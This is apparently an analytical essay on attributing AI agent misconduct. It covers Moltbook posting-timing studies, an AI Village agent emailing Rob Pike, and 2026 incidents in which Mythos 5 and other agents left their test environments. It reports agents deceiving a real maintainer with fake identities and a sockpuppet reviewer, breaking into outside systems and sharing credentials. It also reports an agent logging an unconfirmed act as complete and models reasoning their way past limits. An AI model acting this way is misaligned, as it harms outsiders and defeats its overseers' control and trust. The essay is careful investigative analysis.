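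Li found that four accounts produced 131,399 comments, almost all on 5 February, which was nearly a third of the comments in the first part of the dataset. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li took this mechanical precision as evidence that one person controlled all four. The inference is reasonable, although Li admits that the accounts' comments were more varied than usual, which counts against a single operator. Li therefore treats regular timing as a sign of human control in one part of the paper and of autonomy in another. Both readings can be right, because timing shows how software sent a message but not who decided its content. The same applies to MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity.

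### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted against which to check the classification. Timing was also not significantly associated with promotional language and similar markers in the posts, or with features of the owners' Twitter accounts (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for both). In the abstract of the first version, Li said that timing "converges" with content and ownership indicators. In the later version, Li treats them as separate dimensions of human influence, because an operator can prompt at regular times or write unpromotional prompts. That is possible, but neither signal then supports the timing classification.

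The main evidence that irregular timing indicates human direction comes from a shutdown of Moltbook. The site went offline after researchers found a security flaw, and when it returned on 3 February it had reset every agent's login token. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had come back first and that the timing measure was therefore detecting a real difference.

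However, owners had to log their agents in again, so the first agents back were those whose owners were paying attention. These owners may also prompt their agents more often, but an owner can log an agent in without telling it to post, so an agent could return within the hour and write every later post unprompted.

Li also gives a conflicting account of the restart. Between 3 and 6 February, 47.9% of active authors looked autonomous, up from 9.2% just before. Li attributes this rise to heartbeat-driven agents, which needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their human operators did. The percentages in the two accounts cover different periods and could both be correct, but the explanations contradict each other. If either order of return counts as confirming the method, the shutdown did not test it. The 36.9% baseline is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% Li reports for the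 whole period.

The outage may have created some of the irregularity. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except during a single 44-hour outage, would have 73 intervals of four hours and one of 44, giving a coefficient of variation of 1.02. It would count as human-influenced only because the website was down. Li mentions discarding intervals under a second but not the one that spans the shutdown. If Li left it in, agents that had posted before the outage and returned promptly would tend to look irregular regardless of who was running them, and the 87.7% would be partly an artefact of the outage.

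The length of the outage is uncertain as well. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 UTC on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. Lewis, working from a different copy of the site's data, quotes posts dated 1 and 2 February, which fall between those times. Any comparison of content before and after the shutdown depends on these dates being right.

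### Tracing six viral phenomena

For each of six themes, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest item that contained them, and classified its author by timing. Li then compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
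| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed (0.88) | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

The paper's most quoted result, that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous agent, is roughly what one would expect if an account's timing had nothing to do with whether it starts one. Li could classify only four of the six first authors, and only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. If the four had been drawn at random from those accounts, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%, and the chance that at least three would be irregular is about 39%.

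The falls in popularity are no stronger as evidence. Li counts a theme as human-seeded if its first author was irregular or if its share of posts more than halved after the restart. Li classified the anti-human manifestos as human-seeded on the second condition alone. But crazes fade on their own, and many new agents joined in the same period. Talk of "my human", which Li attributes to a phrase in Moltbook's own instructions to agents, fell further than three of the human-seeded themes.

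The first consciousness post discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought its sophistication pointed to careful human composition, but a language model can easily write such a post. The description resembles "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent called Dominus that Lewis mentions, although nobody has confirmed that they are the same. Lewis classes Dominus as automated because it published comments too quickly for a person, including a 601-character comment posted 0.43 seconds after the previous one. If the two posts are the same, the account's irregular posts suggest human influence while its rapid comments suggest automation. Both may be true, since the speed rules out a person typing each comment but not a person suggesting the subject.

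### Anyone could post as an agent

The security flaw itself is more direct evidence that people could pose as agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook's website sends to every visitor. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about who may read and change each row, but Moltbook had not set any. The key therefore gave anyone full access to the database, including the login tokens of 1.5 million registered agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent.

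Visitors could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one on the live site. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same underlying flaw, and 404 Media reported that the flaw would let anyone take control of the agents and post whatever they wanted. Moltbook closed the last security hole at 01:00 UTC on 1 February.

The four first posts that Li dates all appeared between 28 and 30 January, before Moltbook fixed the flaw, so their text and authorship are less certain. A stranger could have written a post under an agent's name without its operator knowing, and neither the timing measure nor an honest operator's account would reveal this.

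The fix did not stop owners from posting as their own agents. Wiz found that a person could do so with an ordinary web request, and that Moltbook had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI or a human with a script. Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, made the same point to Fortune (2026). Moltbook later introduced a test meant to keep people from posing as agents, but it was unreliable. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around the platform's agent verification to run high-volume spam. Lewis reports that the test also briefly suspended eudaemon_0, an agent that once posted two comments, each over 700 characters long, less than a thousandth of a second apart.

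This evidence shows what people could do, but not how often they did it. Wiz also found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each, and called the network largely "humans operating fleets of bots". But these figures only measure ownership. Someone who registers 88 agents and leaves them running has not written their posts, and is less likely to be directing each agent than someone who owns just one.

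### What the 54.8% counts

Retellings have conflated the timing study with the database flaw. Complex, for example, reported that Li found many humans writing as their agents. Li's 54.8% figure doesn't show that, or that people posing as bots produced that share of the activity on Moltbook.

The figure is a share of the accounts with five or more posts. It corresponds to 5,387 agents, or 9.6% of the 55,932 in the dataset. It cannot be converted directly into a share of posts, because the accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted more often than the human-influenced ones, at a median of 11.3 posts a day compared with 5.0.

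"Human-influenced" is also much broader than "written by a human". Li uses it for any prompting that disturbs the schedule, and says the method cannot distinguish manipulation from harmless testing or ordinary collaboration. One agent that Lewis quotes, S1nth, wrote that its owner had told it to go and post while he scrolled through his phone. If that is true, the owner prompted the post at an irregular moment but the model still chose what to write, so this would not be operator direction of any particular claim S1nth made.

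Some of the confusion comes from the paper. Li states as fact that "a human prompted an agent to post about consciousness", which irregular timing can't establish. Li is more careful elsewhere, acknowledging the lack of verified examples and calling for experiments in which researchers know which agents a person has prompted. In an author's note, Li adds that the paper was written in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and may contain errors. Li published the analysis code so that others could check it.

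### Later timing studies

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) at the University of Passau applied the same statistic to a longer record and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Of the 100 busiest agents that were still active after 40 days, 99 were irregular, with coefficients above 0.7, and the researchers took this as a sign of automation. These agents worked in bursts, often several actions a second, followed by long pauses. Of 545,833 intervals between actions, 26% were shorter than one second.

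The two studies do not contradict each other about individual accounts, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and looked only at the most active agents. The studies show that an irregular record can come from a script sending its output in batches. Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether the actions fitted a random-arrival pattern, which they regard as the natural starting assumption for agents that react to a shared feed, and found the actions far more tightly bunched. For these agents, batching therefore explains the timing better than independent reactions do, but a batch job can carry out either a person's order or a standing routine.

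They also found that Moltbook changed its instructions to agents six times in those 40 days. The version they quote tells agents to check the site every 30 minutes, whereas Li assumed four hours or more. The daily number of posts halved after Moltbook redesigned the heartbeat instructions in March. Such a change alters the intervals of thousands of agents at once without any action by their owners.

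*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compares two timing filters on 10,659 agents matched to their owners' Twitter accounts. Li's threshold of 1.0 flagged 20.1% of them as human-influenced. The other filter flagged the 8.8% that showed at least three of four signs of human hours: few posts overnight, a break of more than 12 hours, unusually uneven activity and posting almost entirely at weekends. Li's threshold flagged more than twice as many agents, and nobody knows which filter was more accurate. The second filter uses US Eastern time for every owner, so it could easily miss someone typing from Europe or Asia. Neither percentage is directly comparable with Li's 54.8%, since the samples differ and these agents averaged only about four posts each.

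### Writing style

Style might be a better guide, because people and models write differently. Agents on Moltbook have distinct styles. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier using word frequencies matched 89.6% of Moltbook texts to the right account, compared with 45.8% of Reddit texts. An agent's posts also varied 36% less in length than a Reddit user's. The gap remained when each author contributed the same number of texts, so agents posting more doesn't fully explain it.

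Li reported that Moltbook authors did not develop consistent signatures. That result probably differs from the classifier's because Li compared the overall meaning of posts, while the classifier used their wording. An agent can change the subject with every post and still write in the same style.

If an account's style is usually stable, a change in it can be detected. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which did not verify that the accounts it studied were non-human, suggests checking whether each account keeps a consistent stylistic fingerprint. This check could test the claim that MJ Rathbun's tone changed with the attack on Shambaugh. But a change in style might come from a different model or an edited persona file rather than a person taking over. A consistent style would not rule out that a person ordered the attack, because an agent told to attack someone would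 presumably write in its usual style.

Comparing an agent's writing with its operator's is riskier still. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* measured 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style in owners' tweets and their agents' posts, and found significant correlations for 37 of them. Agents tended to use more capital letters, write longer texts and use words such as "we" and "they" more often when their owners did. Most of the correlations remained significant after accounts flagged as possible puppets were removed (36 of the 37 with the human-hours filter and 32 with Li's threshold).

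According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that agents pick up their owners' habits through long interaction, although the study had no access to the configuration files or private conversations and does not claim proof. Undetected puppets could also account for some of the resemblance, because both filters are uncertain. In either case, a shared style is not enough to show that an operator directed a post, because the agent may have picked up the style from the operator's messages and then written the post unprompted. The correlations are also weak, with the strongest at 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. They emerge across thousands of pairs and would be little evidence in a single case.

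### Identifying the model behind a text

Style can also help identify which model wrote a text. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) summarises earlier results. Bisztray and colleagues trained a classifier that identified which of five models had written a piece of code with 95.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Guo and colleagues found consistent differences in grammar and rhetoric between families of models. Przystalski and colleagues reliably distinguished human from machine writing, even in short samples.

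A classifier that separates human from machine text could expose someone who typed a post by hand, but not an operator who ordered the post and let the model write it.

Naming the model would be more useful in the matplotlib case, where the operator switched between models and the one that wrote the attack is unknown. But a classifier trained on five models can only attribute text to one of those five, even when a sixth wrote it. Instructions in a persona file to have strong opinions may also shift an agent's style away from the training samples. An investigator would need text from each candidate model running with MJ Rathbun's own files, and enough posts known to come from a single model.

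## What complete transcripts can and cannot settle

Investigators usually cannot read what a person told an agent, so they fall back on timing and style. A complete transcript includes what the person said, and often some of the reasoning the model wrote between actions.

### The thank-you email to Rob Pike

In the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, agents built on several companies' models pursue a shared goal while the public watches. Sage publishes the transcripts. On Christmas Day 2025, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

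AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own page for that week, reproduces the message that set the goal. In it, one of the organisers told ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The message does not mention Pike, programmers or email.

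In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) extracted the agent's record of events from data on the project's website. The agent noted at 18:37 UTC that it had found Pike's address. Six minutes later it recorded the email as the day's third completed act, because Gmail had reported the message sent and the Sent folder had gone from 58 items to 59, although Pike had confirmed nothing. The operator had therefore directed a campaign of kindness but not this email, and the agent had dropped the requirement that the recipient confirm the act, which an unanswered email could not meet.

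A quirk of Claude Opus 4.5 probably doesn't explain the unsolicited emails, since agents running other models sent them too. Claude Haiku sent 24 emails on the first day, Opus sent 11, and GPT-5.2 wrote to an educational charity. These agents shared a goal, a set of permissions and a group chat, so they may also have copied one another. After the programmers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained, the organisers prohibited unsolicited email and the agents stopped. That suggests the lack of a rule was a cause, although the agents had also read the complaints by then.

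Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, admitted that the team should probably have changed the prompt when agents emailed organisations for an earlier goal. Willison thought the real fault was letting agents email strangers without human review. He also saw people blame Anthropic because the email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", although Anthropic did not help run the experiment.

The week's story on AI Digest's page is a summary by another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that it may be inaccurate. It ends with the claim that the agents "genuinely wanted to be kind", but the emails, checks and cheerful progress notes in the transcripts cannot establish what an agent wanted.

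### The AI Security Institute's incident

What an agent wanted or believed became a much more serious question in July 2026, when an agent tried to deceive an open-source maintainer during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must break into to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, on an established range and a new one. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity, to measure everything the models could do.

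In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 looked outside the range and chose a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project, researched the maintainers and used false identities to press one of them to accept it. When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and had a second account vouch for the code as an independent reviewer. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, includes a summary of the agent's reasoning about when to post the second account's comment, "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

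The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm. AISI reviewed the transcripts and counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July.

The transcripts show whether the operator ordered the conduct, which remained unknown in the matplotlib case. AISI, the operator, reports that it told the agent to solve the range and never instructed it to deceive anyone. This is AISI's account of its own actions, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), its follow-up study, says that a few researchers at Anthropic could also analyse the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic would have had good reason to publicise an order from AISI, but it described the conduct as a failure of its model.

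### The difference between the models

AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and 2 to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other nine affected runs were therefore Mythos 5's, so the two models can be compared by run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

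Fisher's exact test estimates how easily chance could produce the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It takes the totals as given, here 78 runs of which 10 went wrong, and works out how often a random distribution of those 10 would be this uneven. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, the probability that exactly nine belong to Mythos 5 is:

C(43, 9) × C(35, 1) ÷ C(78, 10) ≈ 0.0157

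The probability that all ten come from Mythos 5 is about 0.0015, which brings the probability of a split at least this unfavourable to Mythos 5 to 0.017. Adding the splits in the other direction that are no more likely than the observed one (none or one of the ten from Mythos 5) gives a two-sided p-value of 0.020.

That figure overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that a Mythos 5 agent had deliberately published its own login details for other agents to use. One run could therefore have led to breaches in several others. If two of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have stayed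 within bounds without this material, the count falls to 7 of 43 and the two-sided result rises to about 0.07.

The comparison also assumes the models faced the same conditions. If Mythos 5 got more of the faulty prompts described below, or more runs on the harder range, some of the gap would come from AISI's setup.

The category "unsanctioned action" is also broad. According to iTnews, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent opened accounts with outside providers and exposed attack tools to the public internet, and four Mythos 5 runs also exposed such tools. These were serious breaches of the test's limits, but they differ from deceiving a maintainer. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The sample of the conduct that made the incident famous is close to a single run, which is too small for any statistical test to compare two models.

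### The institute's causes, part by part

AISI named four factors, which belong to different parts of the agent.

| Factor | Part | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent pursuit of the goal | Model disposition, with encouragement from the system prompt | Varied between runs |
| A prompt that wrongly implied the task had no permitted solution | Configuration: task definition | Some runs |
| Open internet access, without monitoring built for the test | Configuration: permissions and oversight | All runs |
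| No instruction against this use of the internet or against social engineering | Configuration: system prompt | All runs, by AISI's account |

Every run had open internet access, so that access cannot explain why 10 runs went wrong and 112 did not. It was still a cause of the attack, because an agent without a connection could not have reached the maintainer. The same reasoning applies to the missing instruction.

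AISI gives persistence the most weight, writing that the agent fundamentally acted to complete its task. But AISI's system prompt, which Järviniemi and colleagues print, includes the line "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and tells the agent to try different methods and tools. This is ordinary advice for a hacking exercise, and it mentions neither outsiders nor deception. Still, because the prompt asks for persistence, a reader of the transcripts cannot attribute all of it to training.

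The faulty prompt is the hardest factor to weigh. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. It adds that the fault does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went beyond the limits even when they had the instructions they needed. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on preventing misalignment in autonomous systems, also stresses this point.

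The observation proves that an agent could go wrong without the faulty prompt, but not how much the prompt contributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AISI had misconfigured 20 of the 122 runs. If 8 of those 20 went wrong and only 2 of the other 102, the fault would have raised the rate from 2% to 40%. If 2 of the 20 went wrong and 8 of the other 102, the rates would be 10% with the fault and 8% without it, and the fault would hardly matter. AISI's sentence would be true in both cases. An agent with correct instructions might also have come across accounts or advice left by an agent with faulty ones, so a correct prompt would not mean that the run was free of the fault's influence.

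### Whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person

When a person deceives someone they think is a character in an exercise, they do something different from knowingly deceiving a stranger. AISI had the whole transcript, but in its August report it could not say which description fitted the agent better and called the picture mixed.

iTnews quotes a passage of reasoning in which the agent concludes that GitHub is probably "genuinely real". The agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise, which is consistent with that conclusion because a test designer could plant a fictional developer on the real GitHub. The agent's scheming about the second account also does not show whether it believed the developers were real, because an agent trying to win a game against a fictional reviewer would plan its deception in the same way.

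The agent's own notes made the problem worse. A long task fills the model's context, so the surrounding program has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. In its summaries, Mythos 5 called the developers "personas" and described parts of the real world as simulated. It therefore began each new stretch of the run with an earlier guess restated as background. When an investigator finds "persona" late in the transcript, the agent may have made a fresh judgement or repeated one from its notes.

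Järviniemi and colleagues tried to get past this by replaying the attack. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the developers fell outside the authorised targets and that an attack would affect real people. In separate runs from each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. When the model continued, a simulator invented the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet.

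When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in all 25 replays even when given all 16 clarifications.

If the agent had attacked because it took the maintainer for a fictional character, evidence that changed its answer about the maintainer should also have changed its conduct. Its conduct stayed the same, which suggests that the attack did not depend on that idea. This is the best evidence available on the question, and a closer reading of the original transcript could not have provided it.

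A model's answer to a direct question about harm still does not show that the agent knew it was harming someone and went ahead. A different copy of the model carried out the attack, and the question brings up harm, which an agent focused on its task might never have considered. Across the models tested, written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the replays that ended in an attack. Many of the remaining attacks look more like recklessness than a knowing choice.

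The results also depended on how the question was worded. Järviniemi and colleagues found that most of the models they tested would attack in situations where the models said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, a clear gap between what the models said and what they did remained for only three models, including Mythos 5.

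The replay may also have caused some of the persistence. Even with all the clarifications, the summary still included the attack in a ranked list of next steps, so the model received a plan together with reasons to abandon it. The category of continued attack was also fairly broad, since it covered preparations as well as attempts, and another Anthropic model, Opus 5, classified the results.

Information about harm had not changed the agent's conduct, but most replays ended differently when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the agent to undo what it had already done to the developers. Mythos 5 then continued in 3 of 25 replays instead of all 25. The researchers rightly found the three failures concerning, but the other 22 replays support AISI's view that the missing instruction mattered. However, the order named the people to leave alone, which AISI could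 not have done before the test. A general rule against involving outsiders might have worked less well.

### Reasoning that follows the conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues describe their findings as "motivated reasoning", meaning that Mythos 5 tended to reach whichever conclusion let it continue. They collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In the most common one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the test's designers. Human developers who use such assistants have the same file, so it was about as likely to be there whether the maintainer was a human or a planted agent, and it should have left the odds almost unchanged.

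Every bad argument they recorded favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is suggestive, but less so than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a weak argument for a true conclusion is harder to spot. Their stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made these errors more often than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

They also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the 25 replays with all the clarifications. As the attack went on, it answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5 reviewed what the agent had seen in the meantime and judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the replays and in favour of one in only 1. Mythos 5 therefore came to state the belief more often even though the new evidence rarely supported it, as one would expect if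 the justification followed the conduct.

This weakens written reasoning as evidence of motive. A line such as "the target is simulated" may be the reason for an act, or the model may have written it before an act it would have committed anyway. The only way to tell is to change the model's belief in an experiment and see whether it still commits the act.

After separate incidents in its own testing, Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September 2026 it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. An agent's answers to an investigator after the fact therefore depend partly on the audience.

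Readers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, because some providers have a second model write one and return that instead. AISI's published extract about the second account came from such a summary. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran their replays with summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained text refusing to continue with the task. The original incident also contained such a refusal. The researchers believe the summarising model wrote these refusals because it was refusing to summarise the material.

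Without that explanation, a reader would see an agent refuse on ethical grounds and then carry on anyway, and might take this as proof that it knew it was doing wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore used the full text when they analyzed reasoning. They still list their reliance on it as a limitation, because the model under investigation wrote it and they had no clear way to verify it.

They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task. They call their evidence indirect because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. A transcript begins after training has ended, so it can show a tendency but not its origin.

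### What the developers and critics made of it

Both developers first pointed to the conditions of the test. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), said the evaluations had reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. Anthropic made a similar point and announced an internal review, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic noted that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic's own incidents had involved access by mistake.

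These statements are accurate, and AISI says the same about its test. They are relevant to how likely an ordinary user is to encounter such conduct. If the filters would have blocked the attack, switching them off may well have been a cause of it, but that doesn't explain why the model tried to deceive someone.

Anthropic's position shifted in October, when it published its own analysis on the same day as AISI's. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Replays give each model the same history, so they are better evidence of a difference between models than AISI's original runs. But every replay started partway through a run that had already led to an attack, so the 83% is not a rate for fresh runs. Dir.bg's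 *AI модел продължил кибератака въпреки предупреждения за вреда на хора* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Mythos 5 continued in 98% of cases after being told that it was harming people. That agrees with AISI's finding that information alone changed little.

Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the conduct immediately. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes it as adding that the underlying failures "are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these". The claim about flagging depends on which system is meant. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, its live monitors would have caught Mythos 5, but a monitor that reviews written reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

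Willison mainly blamed AISI's choices. He was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, and thought that with the filters off as well, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". This is a fair criticism of the operator's foresight, and AISI concedes that it did not revisit its internet access policy quickly enough as models improved. But those choices do not fully explain the attacks. AISI found no unsanctioned action in 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs or in any of the 44 runs with the five other models, even though those agents also had open internet access.

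AISI emphasised the deception. Liu and Gold of CNN quote it as saying that it had never seen deception of this severity aimed at a real person, "unprompted, in the real world". *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), placed the incident at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale and stressed that nobody had specifically authorised the actions. "Unprompted" is right if it means that no one asked for deception, but it would be wrong to infer that the prompts played no part, given the faulty task descriptions and the instruction to keep trying.

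No one other than the operator and the developer has given an assessment yet. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, conduct an independent review, and in October it was sharing the transcripts with METR for the review. METR could use them to establish how many of the ten affected runs had the faulty prompt and in how many the agent had used what earlier agents left behind.

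## What developers have blamed for their own agents' breaches

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had trained the models, run the agents and kept the transcripts, so they knew far more about the causes than the affected organisations did. They also had a commercial interest in blaming the test environment rather than the model, because a fault in the model would give customers reason to doubt every product that uses it. Their statements therefore deserve most trust where they hurt the company making them or where an outsider could check them.

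### Anthropic's July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, after OpenAI's disclosure had led the company to search 141,006 of its own test runs. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, and three models got into real systems:

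- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's application.

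Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the program that runs the model. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environment, and thought it was arguably reasonable for the models to take real systems for simulated ones. It was also encouraged that the internal model, the newest of the three, stopped when it identified its target as real.

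The July account already contained evidence that the model was at fault. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic said that, whatever the agent believed, the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour. But Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up, relying largely on the reasons the models had written down.

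Responsibility for the set-up is unclear. In July, Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, said neither company knew about the open connection, and said both could have checked more carefully. On 31 August, it placed the misconfiguration inside a third party's environment, which suggests Irregular was more responsible. Anthropic was involved in the misunderstanding, so its account cannot settle how to divide the fault. It said in July that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

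The victims could not test Anthropic's explanation either, because none of them had noticed the intrusions.

### What moved the account towards the model

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that named two tendencies in its models. The first, biased reasoning, is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The second, recklessness, is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The new evidence came mostly from replaying the same transcripts with changes and questioning the models along the way.

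Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed separate copies of the model each result the agent had received from its tools, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly described incoming evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. Inability therefore doesn't explain the mistake, but the gap between these figures exaggerates the model's bias, because the copies had not read Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access and were answering a direct question that nobody had asked the original agent.

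Another test largely avoids this problem. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. It did so in only about 15% by action 250, and almost never when it published the package around action 1,400. The false statement had been in the prompt throughout, so it cannot explain the fall on its own. The last part of the fall followed a compaction of the agent's context, so the configuration may have contributed there.

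Anthropic also changed what the agents read just before they acted:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits immediately before the action | 90% stopped, compared with 0% without it |
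| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a real business | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Fell to 23%, mostly harmless reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Fell to 0% |
| Internal research model | Permission to quit without penalty if the environment failed | Always quit within four turns of losing its target |

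The results for Mythos 5 support Anthropic's new account. With signs that its environment was real, the model said the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted as often as before. Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It usually said the company was real but claimed to have permission. When researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

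The same results also show how much the set-up mattered. Telling the model the truth about the internet, setting a clear limit or giving it a permitted way to quit each stopped most or all of the misconduct in at least one test. Anthropic's original prompts contained a false statement about the internet and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The prompts and the models' tendencies were both causes, if a cause is something without which the act would not have happened.

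Replays also undermined Anthropic's main reason for optimism in July, which was that the internal model had stopped after recognising a real company. When researchers restarted the model from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The original stop was probably luck, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually.

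### Comparisons between models and the training decision

To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Anthropic gave nine models the transcript of Mythos 5's run up to the point where it committed to the attack. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23% of replays, while the others declined in 53% to 100%. In a simulated recreation of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 12% to 39% for seven other models. These comparisons are better evidence of a model disposition than the original incidents, which involved different tasks. They are still limited, because an automated tester adapted the recreation as it went and because a model that called the recreation fake was correct.

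Anthropic overstated the pattern when it wrote that Mythos 5 did worse than every other production model in all the recreations. In a sandbox test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, no production model attacked.

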